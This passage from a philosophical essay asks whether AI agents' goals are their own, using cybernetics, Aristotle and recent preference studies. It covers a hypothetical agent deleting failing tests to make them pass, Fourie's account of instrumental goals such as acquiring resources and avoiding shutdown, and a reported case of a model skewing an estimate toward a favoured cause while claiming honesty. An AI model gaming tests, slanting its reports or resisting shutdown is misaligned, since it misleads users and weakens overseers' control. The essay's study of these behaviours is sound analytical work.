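How far the tendency works through the agent's own parts depends on what counts as a part.

| What counts as the agent | Instruction | Trained dispositions | Repeated calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| The network and the text it reads | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| The network, the text and the program | Inside | Inside | Inside |

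Suppose an agent is working on a bug and stops when someone deletes its instruction halfway through the job. If the agent is only the network, the deletion removed an outside influence, as when an experimenter removes the food gradient around a bacterium. If the agent also includes the text containing the instruction, the deletion disabled one of its parts, as when someone jams a thermostat's strip, and the agent's behavior appears much more internally mediated.

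Agency depends on the frame here too, and the purpose of the question again usually determines which frame to use. Someone who wants to know whether the agent will recover from a failed test should count the program as part of the agent, because recovery depends on it. A developer whose network runs inside thousands of different programs needs to know which tendencies the network keeps across them, and should draw the boundary around the network alone.

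Moving the boundary outward can't make the end intrinsic, though. A thermostat's dial is part of the thermostat, but somebody else turns it.

### Whether the origin matters

On the behavioural view, it makes no difference who supplied the end. Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 example of a weapon illustrates this. Suppose its designer meant it to follow enemy vehicles, but it actually steers toward any warm body, turning when people turn and picking up their trail again after they hide. Its goal is then to reach those people, whatever the designer had in mind. Tugby adds that behavioural theorists have a reason to leave intentions out, since they want to explain goals without relying on other purposive notions such as intention.

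*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes another example from the same 1950 paper, a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human or mechanical controls are driving. By this standard, the bug-fixing agent has the goal of fixing the bug if it pursues that end persistently and flexibly. If it would just as readily delete the failing tests, then regardless of what the user typed, its goal is to get rid of test failures.

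A system can pursue an imposed goal as robustly as an intrinsic one. An observer can measure the range of circumstances in which a system pursues a goal, how often it succeeds and how many routes it can take, all without knowing where the goal came from. A night nurse asked to keep a stranger's drip running may check it every half hour until morning and forget to eat. Eating serves an end of her own in the strictest biological sense, but she pursues her assignment more reliably. An artificial agent's assigned goal is fragile because a single new sentence can replace it, but a phone call could also change the nurse's assignment.

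In field theory, the answer depends on whether the structure that guides the agent lies inside it, so it changes with where each row of the table draws the agent's boundary. If the agent is the network alone, the instruction resembles a gradient, an outside source of direction that stays available at every step. But the instruction works through the network's trained dispositions, much as the children's noise worked through one swimmer's dislike of it, and doesn't carry the network along as the rip current carried the other swimmer. The agent therefore has some control of its own even on the narrowest boundary, although the theory defines a field so loosely that it is hard to say how much.

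Supporters of the self-maintenance view would say the agent has no end of its own because it has nothing at stake. A bacterium that stops finding food falls apart, but the agent doesn't decay if it fails to fix the bug. If it succeeds, the program stops calling the model. Making the agent earn money to pay for its own computing time would make it somewhat more like the bacterium, but people would still build and repair everything it runs on. The self-maintenance view may be right about what is good or bad for the agent, but it doesn't help a user predict whether the agent will delete the tests.

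On both internalist and interpretivist views, whether an agent has a goal does not depend on who wrote the instruction. An internalist says the agent has the goal if the instruction, or something in the network's activity that encodes it, guides what the agent does. An interpretivist attributes the goal if doing so predicts the agent's behaviour better than the alternatives.

### Imposed ends and what they require

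In *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, Willem Fourie agrees that an AI system's ends come from outside it, but argues that they still produce robust tendencies that nobody specified. He focuses on *instrumental goals*, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, which a system pursues in order to achieve something else.

He points out that people impose ends on an AI system through its training objective, the purpose of the company that deploys it and the user's request, and that these ends can differ.

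Fourie next uses Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*, in which something is necessary given an end, as bricks and beams are if there is to be a house. Likewise, if someone gives a system a distant end in a place where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary even though no designer listed it. Other tendencies arise by accident. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays him a debt. Similarly, a user's request can combine with a quirk of training in a way that nobody planned. Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals, because they can't eliminate them like bugs.

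An end can require something that the system has no tendency to seek. A thermostat can't heat a room without electricity, yet it does nothing to stay plugged in. A system tends to meet its end's requirements only if it can respond to them, either by planning or because training rewarded behaviour that met them. Fourie's examples involve systems trained to plan far ahead, which can do this. His argument therefore applies to the bug-fixing agent, which may well install a missing software library to run its tests, but not to artefacts in general.

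His conclusion is also too strong, because removing the cause of a tendency can remove the tendency. Fourie himself suggests shortening the period over which a system plans, so that it has less need of resources or self-preservation. For an agent that spends ten minutes on one file, this might eliminate the need.

The CoinRun agent is hard to fit into his account. Nobody imposed the end of moving right, so it would have to count as an accident of training. But the agent ran right in level after level, whereas the man in the market met his debtor only once. An end that arose by accident can still be a stable disposition of the system that has it.

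### Taking the instruction away

Antiphon argued that a buried bed, if it sprouted, would produce wood and not another bed. His example suggests separating the sources of an artificial agent's goals by removing its instruction and seeing what it still does.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind. A program called each model repeatedly, giving it a persistent memory and its own earlier output as feedback, but no task. The agents settled into three distinct patterns of behaviour that recurred across runs, and model families differed in their tendencies. Since all the models ran in the same program, those differences probably came from training. The source of the behaviour they shared is harder to trace, because the program still gave each model something to respond to, and a different program might have produced different patterns.

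Reversing the instruction can be more informative than removing it. Suppose a user tells the bug-fixing agent to plant a bug in a practice copy of the software for trainees to find. The agent reads the code, runs the tests, and plants the bug, but then repairs it. Reading and testing are useful for both planting and fixing bugs, so they aren't evidence of a goal beyond the instruction. The repair, however, works against the instruction. If the agent keeps making such repairs under several wordings and in several programs, the tendency probably comes from training. The tests of whether o3 sought its grader's approval similarly put a suspected goal in conflict with other possible goals.

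An agent might also do nothing without an instruction. Its only ends would then be those people gave it, but it would still have a trained disposition to take on ends when asked.

### Preferences that nobody asked for

The best-known evidence that language models have ends beyond their instructions comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The model had to answer A or B. They asked each question in both orders to cancel out any tendency to choose the first option.

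To see whether the answers formed a consistent ranking, they fitted a utility function in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

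This kind of utility function fitted larger models better. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were preference cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. No developer would have chosen some of these preferences. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

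Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o on two scales. On a four-point scale, which forced the model to favour one side, its answers produced a ranking of countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "No preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. The ranking it expressed therefore depended on the lack of a neutral option, but the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o has no ranking, since developers may have trained it to say that all lives are equal. Khan and colleagues note that they averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so the two studies' numbers aren't directly comparable.

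Models' answers to opinion surveys also change with the format of the question. When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words, the shifts were often larger than the typical difference between human respondents in different countries. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found inconsistencies in models' moral preferences that a single phrasing would have hidden.

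Even a perfectly stable ranking needn't be a goal. Software could rank ten thousand films consistently without doing anything to get the best ones made. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three judge models compared the entries without being told what was at stake.

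| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won | Model-task pairs with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Appeal for more effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

Offering to save 1,000 lives did not improve the models' work compared with offering nothing, but asking them to try harder had a large effect. In this experiment, a goal supplied from outside influenced the models far more than the preferences they had expressed.

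Zhou and Ackerman conclude that such preferences don't act as incentives, but one of their results complicates this. Entries written when winning would fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no stated cause. The stakes could therefore affect the work, at least for causes that the models' training had probably taught them to avoid. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the latest frontier models.

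In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found clearer effects in more capable models. They asked for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate passed a threshold. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, revised its assumptions several times while insisting that it was being honest, and answered 36 million. The user had asked only for accuracy, so the instruction doesn't explain why the estimate moved in the good cause's favor.

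In an exploratory experiment, agents were told to send a small sum in bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error. Agents tried more often for recipients they had said they liked, with a correlation of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude and Gemini, but not GPT-5.5, tried most often when they could choose the recipient. Repeating a failed command shows persistence but little plasticity, and an agent might also give up sooner because a recipient seems suspicious. Still, effort changed with the recipient while the program and the request to send money stayed the same, which suggests that the difference came from training.

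The two studies are compatible if models respond more to outcomes their own actions cause than to prizes a sponsor promises. Models' stated preferences are still only a rough guide to what they do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from choices with uncertain results described later actions substantially better than stated preferences did. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in dedicated preference questions than in strategic games.

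The evidence therefore suggests that current models have some unprompted tendencies strong enough to bias an estimate or prolong an effort, but not that they act on a single ranking of outcomes in every task.

### What an attribution is good for

Attributing a goal to an agent mainly helps predict what it will do in untested situations. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts this with saying only that a model reliably gets high reward in training, which is more cautious because it implies nothing about the model's behaviour elsewhere. Attributing a goal implies that the model will keep pursuing the same end when circumstances change, and that it will look for ways to achieve it.

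The reliability of such a prediction depends on how goal-directed the model is, which Carlsmith calls "a spectrum rather than a binary". Brittle rules at one end stop serving the apparent goal after a small change in circumstances, while behaviour at the other end keeps adjusting to serve it. He suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. A bond trader's instincts may beat careful reasoning in the bond market but fail in cryptocurrency. Similarly, an agent that has learned good habits for repairing websites could do badly on pacemaker software, even when given the same instruction.

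Carlsmith also distinguishes clean goal-directedness, in which a general reasoning engine pursues whatever goal is placed in something like a slot, from a messy kind, in which goals, beliefs and skills are tangled together. This affects how to correct an agent. If the prompt fills the slot with an unwanted goal, rewriting the prompt should redirect the rest of the system. If the goal is spread across many habits, a new prompt may leave most of them in place, and developers may have to retrain the model.

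Betley and colleagues provide a real example of the difference. They asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of several. The agents gave higher marks to answers labelled with the names of more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but not in Codex, OpenAI's, so Codex users would do better to hide the labels or wait for a better model. An agent that keeps rewriting finished code may need no change to its prompt or training, only a program that stops calling it.

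Tracing a tendency to its source also helps assign responsibility, because it shows who could have prevented the harm. If the bug-fixing agent deletes the tests because its user wrote "get rid of the failures", the user could have written a clearer instruction. If it deletes them under almost any wording, the developer was in a better position to discover this and retrain the model. Whoever wrote the program could have denied the agent permission to delete files, so all three may share the blame.

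People's responsibility for the harm an agent causes doesn't depend on whether the agent's goal is its own. People who keep a dangerous dog are usually held responsible for its bites, though nobody gave the dog its urge to bite. The designer of Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon never intended it to pursue its victims, but would still be to blame if a simple test would have revealed what it pursued.
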